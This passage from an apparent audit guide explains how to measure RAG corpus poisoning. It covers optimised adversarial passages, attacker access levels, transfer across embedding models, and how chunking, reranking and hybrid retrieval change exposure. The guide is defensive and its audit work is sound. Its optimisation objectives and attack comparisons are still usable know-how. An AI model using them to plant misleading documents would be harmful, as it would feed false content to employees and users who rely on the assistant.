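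Sung and colleagues also replaced the instruction with snippets of equal length from unrelated documents in the collection. This changed almost nothing for BM25. For LSA on NFCorpus, target exposure was 13.3 percentage points higher with the instruction than with the snippets, and for the hybrid it was 3.4 points higher. The experiment doesn't show whether the malicious content contributed to this difference, since any change of text moves the vector. Auditors can still test with harmless text, which gives nearly the same result as a real attack when it accompanies the full question, though it may understate exposure by a few points.

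When all queries were targeted at once, with five planted documents per query in the same index, documents written for one query also appeared for others. Planted text made up 22% of SciFact and 31% of NFCorpus. With LSA on NFCorpus, 80.5% of queries retrieved a document planted for them, but 96.6% retrieved some planted document, and planted text took an average of 7.2 of the ten places. Reporting only target exposure would have missed much of the planted text that was retrieved.

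In the shared test, BM25's target exposure on NFCorpus unexpectedly rose from 87.6% to 97.2% when the other planted documents were added. If the scores stay fixed, adding documents can lower a planted document's rank but can't raise it. Recalculated word statistics or tied scores could have caused the rise, but the paper doesn't explain it. The evidence for interference between queries is therefore more reliable than the comparison of target exposure.

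Rejecting documents that overlap heavily with the query reduced exposure but also removed genuine results. Reordering the results for variety did not change exposure.

### Results when the outsider knows part of the question

Few outsiders know the exact words an employee will type, so Sung and colleagues also planted documents with just two or four words from the question. They chose these words at random after removing common words such as "how" and "the". For the question about food on a work trip, this removal would leave roughly "spend", "food", "work" and "trip".

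| Queries | Average number of usable words | Share of words known, two words | Exposure, two words | Share of words known, four words | Exposure, four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.33 | 27.8% | 50.7% | 55.3% | 94.0% |
| SciFact, 162 long queries | 10.63 | 19.9% | 39.5% | 39.7% | 89.5% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.48 | 80.5% | 84.8% | 97.4% | 90.1% |

The NFCorpus test with "partial" knowledge is mostly a test with complete knowledge, because 57.6% of the queries have at most two usable words and 90.7% have at most four. The 84.8% exposure from knowing two words therefore does not by itself show that NFCorpus is far easier to influence. The long SciFact queries avoid this problem because each has at least eight usable words. On those queries, an outsider who knows a fifth of the words reaches the top ten for 39.5% of queries, and one who knows two fifths does so for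 89.5%.

Company search boxes receive many two-word queries, so the problem will arise in real audits. Auditors can address it by recording the share of words revealed as well as their number, and by reporting short and long queries separately. Short queries are still a weakness, because an outsider can guess "meal allowance" much more easily than a twelve-word sentence. But retrieval of a planted document for a short query shouldn't be described as success with little information, because one or two words can be most or all of the query.

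Knowing a paraphrase of the question is also different from knowing some of its exact words. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Confundo* that when users paraphrased the target question, the success of several earlier attacks fell by a further 40–50%. They measured success by counting wrong answers, which depend on the language model as well as on retrieval, so the figure is only a guide to the change in exposure. To measure exposure directly, the auditor can write the planted document from one version of a question and test it with versions a colleague has written independently.

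The weakest realistic attacker knows only the topic of the questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif gave the attacker half of the questions about a subject, such as Harry Potter, and tested with the other half. Passages filled with the known questions were largely not retrieved for the unseen ones, except by the Contriever models. When the attacker knew only a sample of questions across all subjects, the same method never reached the top 100 results. An auditor can separate the questions in the same way by writing the planted documents from last month's query log and testing them with this month's. Testing with the questions used to write the documents would measure a much stronger outsider than the one the report describes.

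### Gold evidence beside planted text

Exposure and evidence availability together divide the queries into four groups. Sung and colleagues report these shares for the hybrid retriever, with five documents that contain the full question:

| State of the top ten | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence and planted text | 54.7% | 54.5% |
| Gold evidence only | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Planted text only | 45.3% | 36.5% |
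| Neither | 0.0% | 8.4% |

Safe retrieval, in the second row, is practically zero for both collections. Yet in more than half of the queries, the language model would receive the gold document alongside the planted one. Retrieval results don't show how the model would use the two documents, so 0% safe retrieval does not mean that every answer is wrong.

The third row is more worrying because the model has no genuine evidence to contradict the planted text. Planting caused only part of this problem. On the clean SciFact index, 33.7% of queries already had no gold document in the top ten, and planting raised that to 45.3%, a net increase of 11.6 percentage points. For the other queries in this row, the gold documents were already missing before planting, and the company could recover some of them by improving ordinary retrieval.

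It helps to record what each query retrieves before and after planting. If a query moves from "gold evidence only" to "planted text only", the planted text has displaced the gold evidence. If a query retrieves no evidence in either run, the cause may be a missing document, a poor chunk or an incomplete label.

### Sample size and confidence

Suppose the auditor tests 300 queries and no planted document ever reaches the top-k. The true rate, p, could still be above zero. As with repeated canary submissions, the chance that n independent queries all miss the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

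p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this is 0.99%. The approximation 3/n gives 1%. If employees ask 10,000 questions a month and a test of 300 of them finds none exposed, up to about 100 could still be exposed. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to a detector's false alarms and calculates that showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials with no false alarms.

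The formula assumes that the auditor chose the sample size in advance. An auditor who keeps adding queries until the result looks good, or stops early because it does, needs other methods. The formula also assumes that the queries are independent, which they often aren't in retrieval tests. If the 300 queries are five phrasings each of 60 questions, and all five phrasings tend to succeed or fail together, they carry much less information than 300 separate questions. The cautious approach is to use 60 as the sample size and count a question as exposed if any of its phrasings is. If no question is exposed, the upper limit is 4.9%.

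*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recalculated the results of two popular language model tests to account for related questions, and found standard errors that were sometimes over three times as large. Planted documents can be related too. If they all came from one template, a single quirk of that template may explain every failure.

When some planted documents are retrieved, the auditor should report an interval, but the textbook method of adding and subtracting two standard errors is unreliable for small samples and rare events. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that it also failed in simulations with grouped questions. With no exposures, the textbook method gives an absurd interval from 0 to 0. Resampling the queries at random (the bootstrap) fails in the same way, because every resample also contains only zeros. For 12 exposures in 300 independent queries, or 4%, the more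 dependable Wilson method gives a 95% interval from 2.3% to 6.9%.

An auditor comparing two conditions with separate sets of queries needs about 385 queries in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% exposure. Using the same queries in both conditions usually reduces this number, because each query's results can be compared directly. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes this sample-size calculation and can resample whole groups of related queries instead of single ones.

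Testing more queries does not show whether documents that the auditor didn't try would be retrieved. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly warns that seeing no harmful events does not prove that a drug is harmless, and tells readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Chang and colleagues found zero exposure on all 11 collections with unmodified documents, but documents optimised against the embedding model reached the top five for nearly every question on most of the collections. The upper limit of 1% therefore applies only to these planted documents, this index and the kind of queries in the sample.

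### When the auditor sees only answers and citations

Auditors of a commercial service often can't see the retrieval log, but they can still plant documents containing a marker and check whether the answer includes the marker or cites the document. Either result is good evidence that the document was retrieved. As with canary documents, a missing marker is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

The auditor observes r × v, where r is the share of queries for which the planted document reaches the top-k, and v is the share of those cases in which the answer or its citations reveal it. Since v can't exceed 1, the observed rate is a lower bound on r. If the marker appears in 12 of 300 answers, the observed rate is 4%. If half of the retrievals leave a trace, the true retrieval rate is about 8%. Allowing for chance, the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.3%, is the safer minimum to report.

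Commercial systems differ greatly in how much they reveal. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten relevant pages per answer and cited five. Google's Gemini models gave no citation in 92% of answers. Later systems may be more open. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) collected 112,000 answers from ten search-enabled models and found that 7.2% of them had no citations. The two studies used different questions and settings, so we can't attribute the gap to greater openness alone. Even an answer with citations may omit a planted page that the system retrieved.

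A vendor's search logs can have the same gap. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's logs for GPT-4o listed only the pages the model cited, because the number of pages logged almost perfectly matched the number cited. An auditor can test for this by asking a question that only a canary document can answer, then checking whether the log also lists the other pages a search would probably return.

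The lower bound holds only if there are no false positives. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations in the same study pointed to pages that were not in its search log, so a model may cite an address without having fetched it in that search. Using an invented word or a random web address as the marker prevents this, because the model could not have guessed it. The auditor should also use a fresh account for each query where possible, because the marker can reappear from a cache or a saved conversation after a single retrieval.

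The choice of harmless text affects v. A model is unlikely to mention a bicycle scheme when someone asks about food, so the marker should be in a sentence that fits the question, such as "The travel desk files meal questions under the reference qavolimtek." This makes the marker more likely to appear in the answer without giving anyone a false meal allowance.

A result of zero is much harder to interpret without the retrieval log. If no marker appears in 300 answers, the visible rate is probably below 1%, but the upper limit on the retrieval rate is 1% divided by v, which is 2% if v is 50% and 10% if v is 10%. If the auditor has no estimate of v, the test sets no useful upper limit. The operator can supply one by releasing the log for a random sample of the test queries, which is often easier to get approved than full access.

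## Testing with documents optimised against the retriever

Tests with hand-written documents measure how often an outsider can get text retrieved with ordinary effort. A determined outsider can use software to try thousands of versions of a text and keep those that the embedding model places closest to the expected question. An auditor who tests only hand-written documents may therefore underestimate the system's exposure. Adding planted documents optimised by this kind of search gives an estimate of the worst case.

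Optimising a passage can make a large difference even when the outsider knows the exact question. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested MiniLM, a small and very popular public model, on 50 questions. Passages that repeated the question ranked first for only 10% of them, while optimised passages ranked first for every question, both with MiniLM and with the other eight models in the study. On MiniLM, the average cosine similarity to the question was 0.62 for passages that repeated it and 0.97 for optimised ones.

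Hand-written documents sometimes reach the maximum exposure without optimisation. In the tests by Sung and colleagues, for example, documents containing only the question reached the top ten for every query with BGE-small. It therefore makes sense to run the hand-written test first and optimise only where exposure could still increase.

### The objective

Let Q be the set of questions the outsider expects, |Q| their number, and E(x) the vector of a text x, scaled to length 1. The search looks for the text a with the highest average similarity to those questions:

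a* = argmax over a of (1/|Q|) Σ E(q) · E(a), summed over all q in Q

"Argmax" means the text for which the value is largest. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, used this objective with dot products, which equal cosines when the vectors have length 1. Since E(a) appears in every term, the questions can be averaged first, as Ben-Tov and Sharif point out:

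average similarity = m · E(a), where m = (1/|Q|) Σ E(q)

The search therefore has a single target vector, m, however many questions there are. It also uses nothing from the corpus, so keeping the company's documents secret does not prevent it.

Average similarity is only a proxy for exposure, which depends on whether the document outranks the k-th chunk for each question. Suppose a document must lie within 25 degrees of a question to be retrieved. If two questions are 20 degrees apart, a document halfway between them is 10 degrees from each and is retrieved for both. If they are 90 degrees apart, the halfway document is 45 degrees from each and is retrieved for neither. Its average cosine is still 0.71, higher than the 0.50 of a document that matches one question exactly and is retrieved for it, so maximising the average favours the document that is retrieved for neither question. Zhong and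 colleagues deal with this by grouping similar questions and producing one passage for each group.

For any number of questions, the highest average similarity a document can reach is still the length of m, which is the square root of the average cosine over all pairs of questions, including each question paired with itself. If that average is 0.9, as it might be for many phrasings of one question, the limit is 0.95. If it is 0.2, the limit is 0.45, and genuine chunks will usually score higher. An outsider who wants to reach widely spread questions needs more documents, however much the search improves.

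### One question, a topic or every question

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues tried the hardest version, with passages meant to be retrieved for questions on any subject. They optimised passages of 50 tokens (words or word fragments) on the training questions of a public collection, then counted how many unseen test questions had at least one of these passages in their top 20 results. The table gives their results on Natural Questions.

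| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several collections | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 passages, every retriever returned one of them for at least half of the questions. Contriever is unusually easy to influence, so its figures are not typical. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out that the method assumes the outsider has access to a complete set of training questions.

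Most of these passages did not have to contain a particular message. When Zhong and colleagues fixed a false sentence at the start and optimised only the rest, exposure on Contriever fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. An auditor should likewise start each test passage with a fixed, harmless sentence, because unconstrained passages overstate what an outsider with a message could achieve.

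Ben-Tov and Sharif kept a fixed message in all their passages and compared three targets on MS MARCO:

| Target | Passages added | Questions with a planted passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One known question | 1 | 100%, with all nine models |
| Unseen questions on one topic | 10 | More than 50% on average, with six of the nine models |
| Unseen questions on any subject | 100 | 5% to 20%, with most models |

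The most important case for an audit is an attacker who knows only the topic of the questions, since anyone can guess that employees will ask about travel expenses. Hand-written tests are also most misleading in this case, because passages that only repeat known questions rarely appear in the results for unseen ones.

In a separate trial, Ben-Tov and Sharif added ten of their topic passages to a copy of the chat application Open WebUI loaded with the seven Harry Potter books. They had optimised the passages on MS MARCO questions, without using the books or the 20 test questions. The application retrieved a planted passage in its top three results for 65% of the test questions, compared with 5% when they planted the message without optimised text.

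Some models make this easier by keeping their vectors close together. With E5, even random pairs of texts have a high cosine, and E5 was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM, whose vectors are more spread out. Ben-Tov and Sharif found the same tendency across the cosine models they tested, but this is a correlation among a handful of models. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spread its vectors more evenly and found no consistent gain in robustness. They also found that retrievers built on large language models resisted optimised passages better than older ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif saw less difference. Two of the three newer models they tested were about as vulnerable as the average older one, and the third was slightly less vulnerable. A newer model therefore still needs to be tested.

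### What the outsider knows about the retriever

The search needs some way to tell whether a change to the text helped, and this depends on the outsider's access.

| Access | How the search uses it | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Gradients estimate which changes of wording would raise the similarity, and the software then checks the promising ones exactly | The company uses a public model |
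| Vectors or similarity scores | The software scores many versions of the text and builds on the best | The company uses a commercial model that anyone can pay to call |
| Search results without scores | The order shows whether one text beats another, but not by how much, so the outsider may score drafts on a different model | A public search page, or an assistant that lists its sources |
| None | The outsider relies on the question's wording, or on a public model that may behave similarly | An internal assistant whose model is not known |

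Full access to the model's weights is a realistic assumption for many companies. Open WebUI, for example, uses MiniLM by default, and anyone can download MiniLM. The auditor should choose the level of access to assume based on what an outsider could find out or guess about the model, including from the defaults of the company's software.

Papers use "black-box" for several of these levels of access, so their results are hard to compare by that label. *PoisonedRAG* uses it to mean that the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever. Its attack text has two parts, one to get the text retrieved and one to make the language model give a chosen false answer. The first part is just the question in the black-box version, while an attacker with the retriever's weights starts from the question and optimises it for retrieval.

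On Natural Questions, the texts led the language model PaLM 2 to the false answer for 97% of questions, with or without optimisation. Optimisation raised the texts' share of the top five places from 96% to 100%, and from 89% to 94% on MS MARCO. Access to the retriever's weights added little because the texts were already on topic and the attacker knew the exact question.

Chang and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who can call the embedding model as often as they can afford. Their method needed up to 150,000 calls for each question, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. On FiQA, a collection about finance, it achieved nearly perfect retrieval with all eight models they tested, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba Cloud. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Repeating the question had worked for only about 20% of queries on the collection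 of long arguments, but about 15 optimised tokens typically raised the rate above 80%.

The calls in such an attack go from the attacker's own account to the provider of the embedding model, so they would not appear in the company's logs, and limiting how often outsiders can query the assistant would not help. The same access can be enough to target a topic. *TROPT* (2026) describes ten passages, optimised using only the programming interface, that text-embedding-3-small retrieved for most questions about Harry Potter from a corpus of about eight million passages.

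In *VerTox* (September 2026), Huang, Datla and colleagues tested an attacker who can see the search results but not their scores. They trained small language models to rewrite the top-ranked page for a question, using a public embedding model, SimLM, to score the drafts. The training also rewarded contradicting the original page and penalised copying the question. They then planted one document per question in eight test collections and counted how often it ranked first.

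With Cohere's commercial embeddings, which were not used in the training, the documents came first for 84% to 89% of questions on average. But much of this success needed no feedback from any retriever. When Huang and colleagues only prompted a larger language model to write misleading pages, those pages came first for 66% of questions. Hand-written test documents can therefore be too weak even when outsiders don't optimise against the retriever, because outsiders can use language models to write fluent, relevant pages. The auditor can add a simple control by having a language model draft harmless text on the topic.

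The trained models did worst when the original page answered the question directly and concisely, which left little room for a planted document to score higher. This comes from a few examples rather than a measured comparison, but it suggests that a company could take the simple precaution of writing a short, direct answer to each of its most common questions, then run the test again.

Huang and colleagues exclude document collections behind a firewall, because their attacker must be able to see the top-ranked page. Their figures apply best to public search and to assistants that show outsiders their sources. An attacker who can only send email into a company's index would have less information for optimising a document.

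### Does a document optimised on one model work on another?

An outsider who can't access the audited model can optimise a document on a public model and hope that it also works against the audited one. Measured transfer rates range from almost zero to nearly 90%.

| Experiment | Optimised on | Tested on | Planted document retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Contriever | The fine-tuned version of Contriever | Less than 0.5% |
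| Zhong and colleagues | Contriever | BM25 | 0% |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 10% |
| Chang and colleagues | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | Eight models | 74% on average |
| Huang and colleagues | SimLM | BGE-base | 74% to 82% |
| Huang and colleagues | SimLM | Cohere's embeddings | 84% to 89% |

The rows use slightly different measures. Chang and colleagues count a document if it ranks in the top five, while Huang and colleagues count only first place. The eight models in the fourth row also seem to include OpenAI's own, so the average for the other seven is probably a little lower. Even so, the results clearly depend a great deal on the method and the pair of models. Documents optimised on one Qwen model worked well on others from the same family, while those optimised on OpenAI's model worked on most of the models tested but poorly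 on Contriever.

The kind of text probably explains part of the range. Zhong and colleagues changed passages token by token, and the resulting text, which no longer reads naturally, may exploit quirks that only one model has. Huang and colleagues produced fluent text about the question, which any good embedding model should place near the question. This would also explain why simple prompting did so well. Li and colleagues found direct transfer largely ineffective when the attacker had no access to the target, but they tested the kind of optimised passages that Zhong and colleagues introduced, so their results don't rule out transfer of fluent text.

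A low transfer rate can also mean that the documents rarely worked even on the model they were optimised for. Huang and colleagues tested HotFlip, a well-known method that replaces tokens using gradients. Its documents came first for only 2% to 8% of questions on SimLM, the model it had optimised them for, and for about 1% on Cohere's embeddings. Because the documents rarely succeeded on SimLM, the Cohere result is very weak evidence about transfer in general.

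An auditor should therefore test every document on the model used to optimise it before trying it on the audited one. If 90 of 100 documents succeed on the first model and 2 on the second, transfer has failed for this method and this pair of models. If only 5 succeed on the first, the auditor needs to optimise the documents better before results on the second can show whether they transfer.

If a properly checked transfer test fails, an outsider limited to that public model and that method would probably not succeed. This is not evidence that the audited model is robust, because an outsider may choose a better source model, write more fluent text, or find out which model the company uses and optimise on it directly. If the audited model is public or commercially available, the auditor has no reason to rely on transfer, since an outsider can use the same model. Transfer matters more for a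 private or fine-tuned model. The result for the fine-tuned Contriever is somewhat encouraging here, but it covers only one pair of models and one early method.

### Running a worst-case test

For topics and for questions in general, the auditor can estimate the worst case without writing any adversarial text. Ben-Tov and Sharif did this by treating the mean vector m as if it were the vector of a planted document. The calculation needs only the stored embeddings and a sample of real questions:

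1. Split the questions on a topic into two halves at random.
2. Average the vectors of the first half and scale the result to length 1.
3. For each question in the second half, calculate its cosine with this mean vector and compare it with the score of the k-th ranked genuine chunk.
4. Report the share of questions for which the mean vector scores higher. This is the simulated target exposure.

To simulate several planted documents, the auditor groups the first half by similarity and uses the mean of each group. This adds nothing to the index, so the auditor can also run the calculation on a copy of the production data.

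In their topic tests, Ben-Tov and Sharif's real passages achieved most of the simulated exposure with every model. The simulation is not a strict upper limit, however, because some other vector may outrank more of the genuine chunks than the mean does, as the example of two questions at right angles shows. It also works less well for retrievers that rank by dot product without scaling the vectors to the same length, because a planted text can then gain from a long vector as well as the right direction. The simulation is useless for a single known question, because the mean is then the question's own vector and always ranks first.

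If the simulated exposure is high, the operator may want proof with real text. A specialist team should do this work, with written permission, a staging copy of the full index and a harmless fixed sentence. As with hand-written documents, the finished text should go through the normal ingestion route. Feeding tokens straight into the model can give a false result, because converting them to text and back may change them. In a single-question test, Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the method of Zhong and colleagues did badly mainly for this reason. On E5, its passages reached the top ten for 35% of questions, compared with 59% for passages that simply repeated the question and 100% for Ben-Tov and Sharif's own method.

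In that comparison, an auditor who had used only the older method would have reported a worst case of 35% for a model on which 100% was possible. Exposure achieved by an optimised document proves that an outsider with the same access could achieve it, but a low result may only mean that the search was weak or made too few attempts. The audit report should therefore state the access assumed, the number of attempts and the result for the hand-written documents on the same questions.

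Optimised texts need the same care as working exploit code, even when their message is harmless, because someone could replace the message and attack another organisation that uses the same embedding model. The team should restrict access to the texts, leave them out of the report, and delete every copy when the test ends.

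## How chunking, reranking and retrieval depth change exposure

Most of the planted documents described so far were tested against a single retriever that ranked whole passages. A deployed system usually also splits documents into chunks, and it may merge two rankings or use a reranker. Any of these steps can drop a planted document that ranked first in the previous step, or promote one that ranked low. An exposure rate measured on one configuration therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate on another, so an audit has to use the production settings.

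Chunk size, reranking and retrieval depth vary a lot between systems. Google Agent Search limits chunks to 500 tokens by default, while Google RAG Engine uses 1,024 with an overlap of 256, according to *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026). The hybrid retriever in *CoverSynth* (2026) merges 20 candidates from each of two lists and returns the top ten without reranking. The one in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) fetches 50 candidates and uses a commercial reranker to choose ten.

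### Following a planted document through the pipeline

Suppose someone plants a page on meal allowances that repeats the employee's question in its first paragraph and gives a false figure in its second. If a chunk boundary falls between the two, the retriever may return only the first chunk, and the language model never receives the figure. Counting this retrieval as exposure would overstate the problem. If each paragraph has its own marker, as in a longer canary document, the auditor can count only the chunks that contain the message.

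The length of the candidate lists can determine whether a planted chunk outranks a genuine one. Suppose the planted chunk ranks first by vector similarity and 21st by word matching, and the system merges the two lists by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each. If each list stops at 20, as in *CoverSynth*, the planted chunk misses the second list and scores only 1/61 (0.0164), below a genuine chunk that ranks 20th in both lists and scores 2/80 (0.0250). If each list stops at 100, as in the hybrid retriever of Sung and colleagues, the planted chunk scores 1/61 + 1/81 (0.0287) and ranks above the genuine one.

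Hybrid retrievers that add scores instead of positions often rescale each list so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Genuine chunks with BM25 scores between 8 and 12 would spread over the whole range, but a planted chunk that scores 20 squeezes them into the bottom third. Differences in wording between the genuine chunks then count for much less, so the planted chunk can change their order even if a later step removes it.

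*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) divides the pipeline into six stages but treats retrieval and reranking as one, which is too coarse to trace a planted chunk. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) separates the two and uses an indicator for each stage, which is closer to what an audit needs.

| Step | What to log | Evidence that the planted message stopped here |
|---|---|---|
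| Chunking | Splitter settings, and each chunk's identifier, text and position in the document | No chunk contains both the message and enough context to match the question |
| Candidate search | Length of each list, filters, and the chunk's rank and score in each | The chunk is in the index but in neither list |
| Score fusion | Method, constants or weights, merged rank, number of chunks kept | The chunk is in a list but not among those kept |
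| Reranking | Model version, the text it received after any shortening, ranks before and after | The chunk was inside the top k before reranking and outside it afterwards |
| Final cut | k, minimum score, removal of duplicates, limit on prompt length, chunks in the prompt | The chunk ranked high enough but is missing from the prompt |

Recording a chunk's rank before and after each step is more informative than recording only whether it survived. With k at 5, a reranker that moves a chunk from 4th to 8th keeps it out of the prompt, whereas a chunk that falls from 7th to 8th would have been left out anyway. The ranks also show which step let a chunk in. If a planted chunk ranks first in BM25 and 80th in vector search, it got in through BM25, and changing the embedding model is unlikely to help.

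### Planted text after chunking and reranking

Many attacks optimise a document as a whole, but the retriever compares the question with chunks. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch by dividing the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity to it. If the document scores 0.80 and its best chunk 0.56, the ratio is 0.70, which they give as the level at which rerankers reliably promote a chunk into the final selection.

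Three earlier attacks, PoisonedRAG, The RAG Paradox and Joint-GCG, had medians of only 0.30 to 0.34 on Natural Questions with chunks of 128 characters, and all 100 documents for each attack fell below 0.70. Joint-GCG optimises for the retriever and the language model together. Nie and colleagues then built an attack that accounts for chunking and reranking, and its median was 0.81 at the same chunk size.

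The study tested all four attacks in two pipelines, one with only a retriever and a language model, and one that added chunking and reranking. The tests covered three question collections and six language models, with Contriever, ANCE and DPR as retrievers and MonoT5 and a BGE model as rerankers. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across collections and language models.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
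|---|---|---|
| *PoisonedRAG* | 84% to 93% | 12% to 17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85% to 94% | 14% to 24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88% to 96% | 27% to 37% |
| Adapted attack | 90% to 96% | 89% to 96% |

An auditor who tested only the older attacks would conclude that the full pipeline removes most of the risk. But the adapted attack restores success almost completely, although in the main setting the attacker has public models of the same type as the target system's.

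These percentages count answers that match the attacker's false claim. They don't measure how often a planted chunk reached the top k, and the paper doesn't state what k was. The two pipelines also differ in both chunking and reranking, so the older attacks' lower success rates can't be attributed to the reranker alone. An experiment that removed parts of the adapted attack might have helped, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which part mattered most.

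The small chunk sizes are another reason for caution. A 128-character chunk holds about 20 words, and the largest size tested, 512 characters, holds fewer than 100. Platform defaults of 500 tokens or more are several times longer. The result for *PoisonedRAG* is also odd. Its texts begin with the question, so the first 128-character chunk would usually contain the whole question and should be about as similar to it as the full text is.

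At ordinary sizes, chunking seems to matter much less. When *Poisoning the Neighborhood* split documents into 512-token chunks with a 128-token overlap, retrieval success rose by 0.30 to 1.13 percentage points. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent difference between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens, or between overlaps of 64 and 100. This is probably because a short planted text fits inside one chunk at any of these sizes.

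Larger chunks can even weaken an attack. Hu and colleagues found that larger chunks made some older attacks more effective because the chunker split their text less often, but made the team's own attack slightly less effective because its shorter text made up less of each chunk. An auditor testing whether someone could edit a wiki page should therefore plant the test paragraph inside a real page. As a separate document, it would have a chunk to itself and might rank higher than the edit would.

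Some systems use late chunking, which reverses the usual order. The embedding model processes the whole document before the software divides the result into chunks, so each chunk's vector reflects some of the surrounding text. With 128-character chunks, late chunking lowered the adapted attack's success rate by about ten percentage points.

*SilentRetrieval* gives a cleaner measurement of reranking, because it counts how often the planted document was retrieved and leaves the documents unchanged. It used Natural Questions, with one optimised document per question:

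| Pipeline | Planted document in top five | Planted document in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors only | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| BM25 and vectors | 68.1% | 79.2% |
| Vectors, then reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% |
| BM25 and vectors, then reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% |

The reranker lowered top-ten exposure by 11.4 points, to 73.2%, a far smaller drop than the collapse in the other study. A larger reranker, MonoT5-base, lowered exposure to 68.4% but added 340 milliseconds to each query, compared with 120 for the smaller one. When the attacker also optimised against the smaller reranker, exposure with that reranker rose to 79.4%.

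Reranking also affects the choice of harmless test text. Nie and colleagues explain that rerankers favour passages that are coherent and answer the question. A test document that repeats a question about food and then describes a bicycle scheme does neither, so the reranker may drop it even though it would keep an attacker's false answer. A safer choice is the correct answer with a marker added, such as "Employees can spend 45 euros a day on food on a work trip. Reference qavolimtek." This text has the form of an attack but doesn't mislead anyone who reads it.

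### Is dense retrieval safer than BM25?

Pereira and colleagues tested all 432 combinations of two question collections, three retrievers, three values of k, three database arrangements, two chunk sizes, two overlaps and two language models. The retrievers were BM25, a dense BGE model and a graph retriever, which follows connections between documents. They measured the planted document's rank, Poison@k (the same as target exposure), and the score margin, which is the best planted document's score minus the best clean document's.

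They summarised the results with a linear regression, in which each coefficient is the average difference from a baseline setting with the other settings held constant. The table lists the five largest coefficients for each measure, with a dash in place of the others.

| Change from the baseline | Poison@k | Rank | Score margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 to graph | −0.170 | +0.475 | −0.317 |
| BM25 to dense | −0.040 | – | −0.402 |
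| HotpotQA to MS MARCO | −0.103 | +0.338 | −0.114 |
| k = 2 to k = 3 | +0.042 | – | – |
| k = 2 to k = 5 | +0.092 | +0.816 | −0.035 |
| One database to two | – | +1.690 | – |
| One poisoned database to two | – | −1.578 | +0.025 |

The figure of −0.170 means that graph retrieval exposed 17 percentage points fewer questions than BM25. If BM25 exposed 90% of questions, the regression would predict 73% for graph retrieval. Dense retrieval exposed only four points fewer than BM25, and raising k from 2 to 5 added nine points. On these averages, a company that switched from BM25 to dense retrieval and also made that change to k would have about five points more of its questions exposed.

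The averages combine collections with very different results. On HotpotQA, exposure was high with every retriever and close to its maximum at larger k, so the advantage of the dense and graph retrievers comes mainly from MS MARCO. The 432 configurations also provide less evidence than their number suggests. They all use the same 100 pairs of questions, and at most 216 have different retrieval results because the language model can't affect retrieval.

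Auditors should compare score margins only within one retriever. BM25 scores have no fixed maximum, while a dense retriever's cosine scores can't exceed 1, and the definition of the margin doesn't mention putting them on a common scale. A margin of 0.4 could therefore be trivial for BM25 and very large for a dense retriever.

Pereira and colleagues' planted passages opened with a sentence containing the question and then repeated its key terms, which raises a passage's BM25 score. Pereira and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of planted text. The limit is important because in Sung and colleagues' test on NFCorpus, the dense model BGE-small returned planted documents for more queries than BM25 did.

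In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) planted pairs of documents with text optimised for vector retrieval in a collection of 67,941 security questions. A pair counted as a success only if both documents reached the top five. With vector retrieval alone, 19 of 50 pairs succeeded. None did when the retriever also used BM25, whether BM25 had 30%, 50% or 70% of the weight.

Thornton then optimised pairs for both rankings at once, and the hybrid retriever returned all 25 of them at every weight, which weakens what looked like a strong case for hybrid retrieval. The paper's lower figure of 20% to 44% also depends on the documents staying out of the results for harmless questions, which is separate from exposure. The second test used only 2,000 sampled documents, so the two results aren't directly comparable. On a Wikipedia sample of the same size, hybrid retrieval didn't help even against pairs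 optimised only for vectors.

None of these experiments supports a general ranking of retrievers by safety. An auditor comparing two retrievers should plant at least one set of documents that repeats the questions' words and another that answers the questions in different words. If the operator has approved worst-case testing, the auditor should add a third set optimised for the whole pipeline.

### Several databases

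Planted documents ranked 1.69 places lower on average when only one of two databases contained planted text, but 0.112 places lower (1.690 − 1.578) when both did. Pereira and colleagues attribute the benefit of the clean database to stronger competition from genuine evidence.

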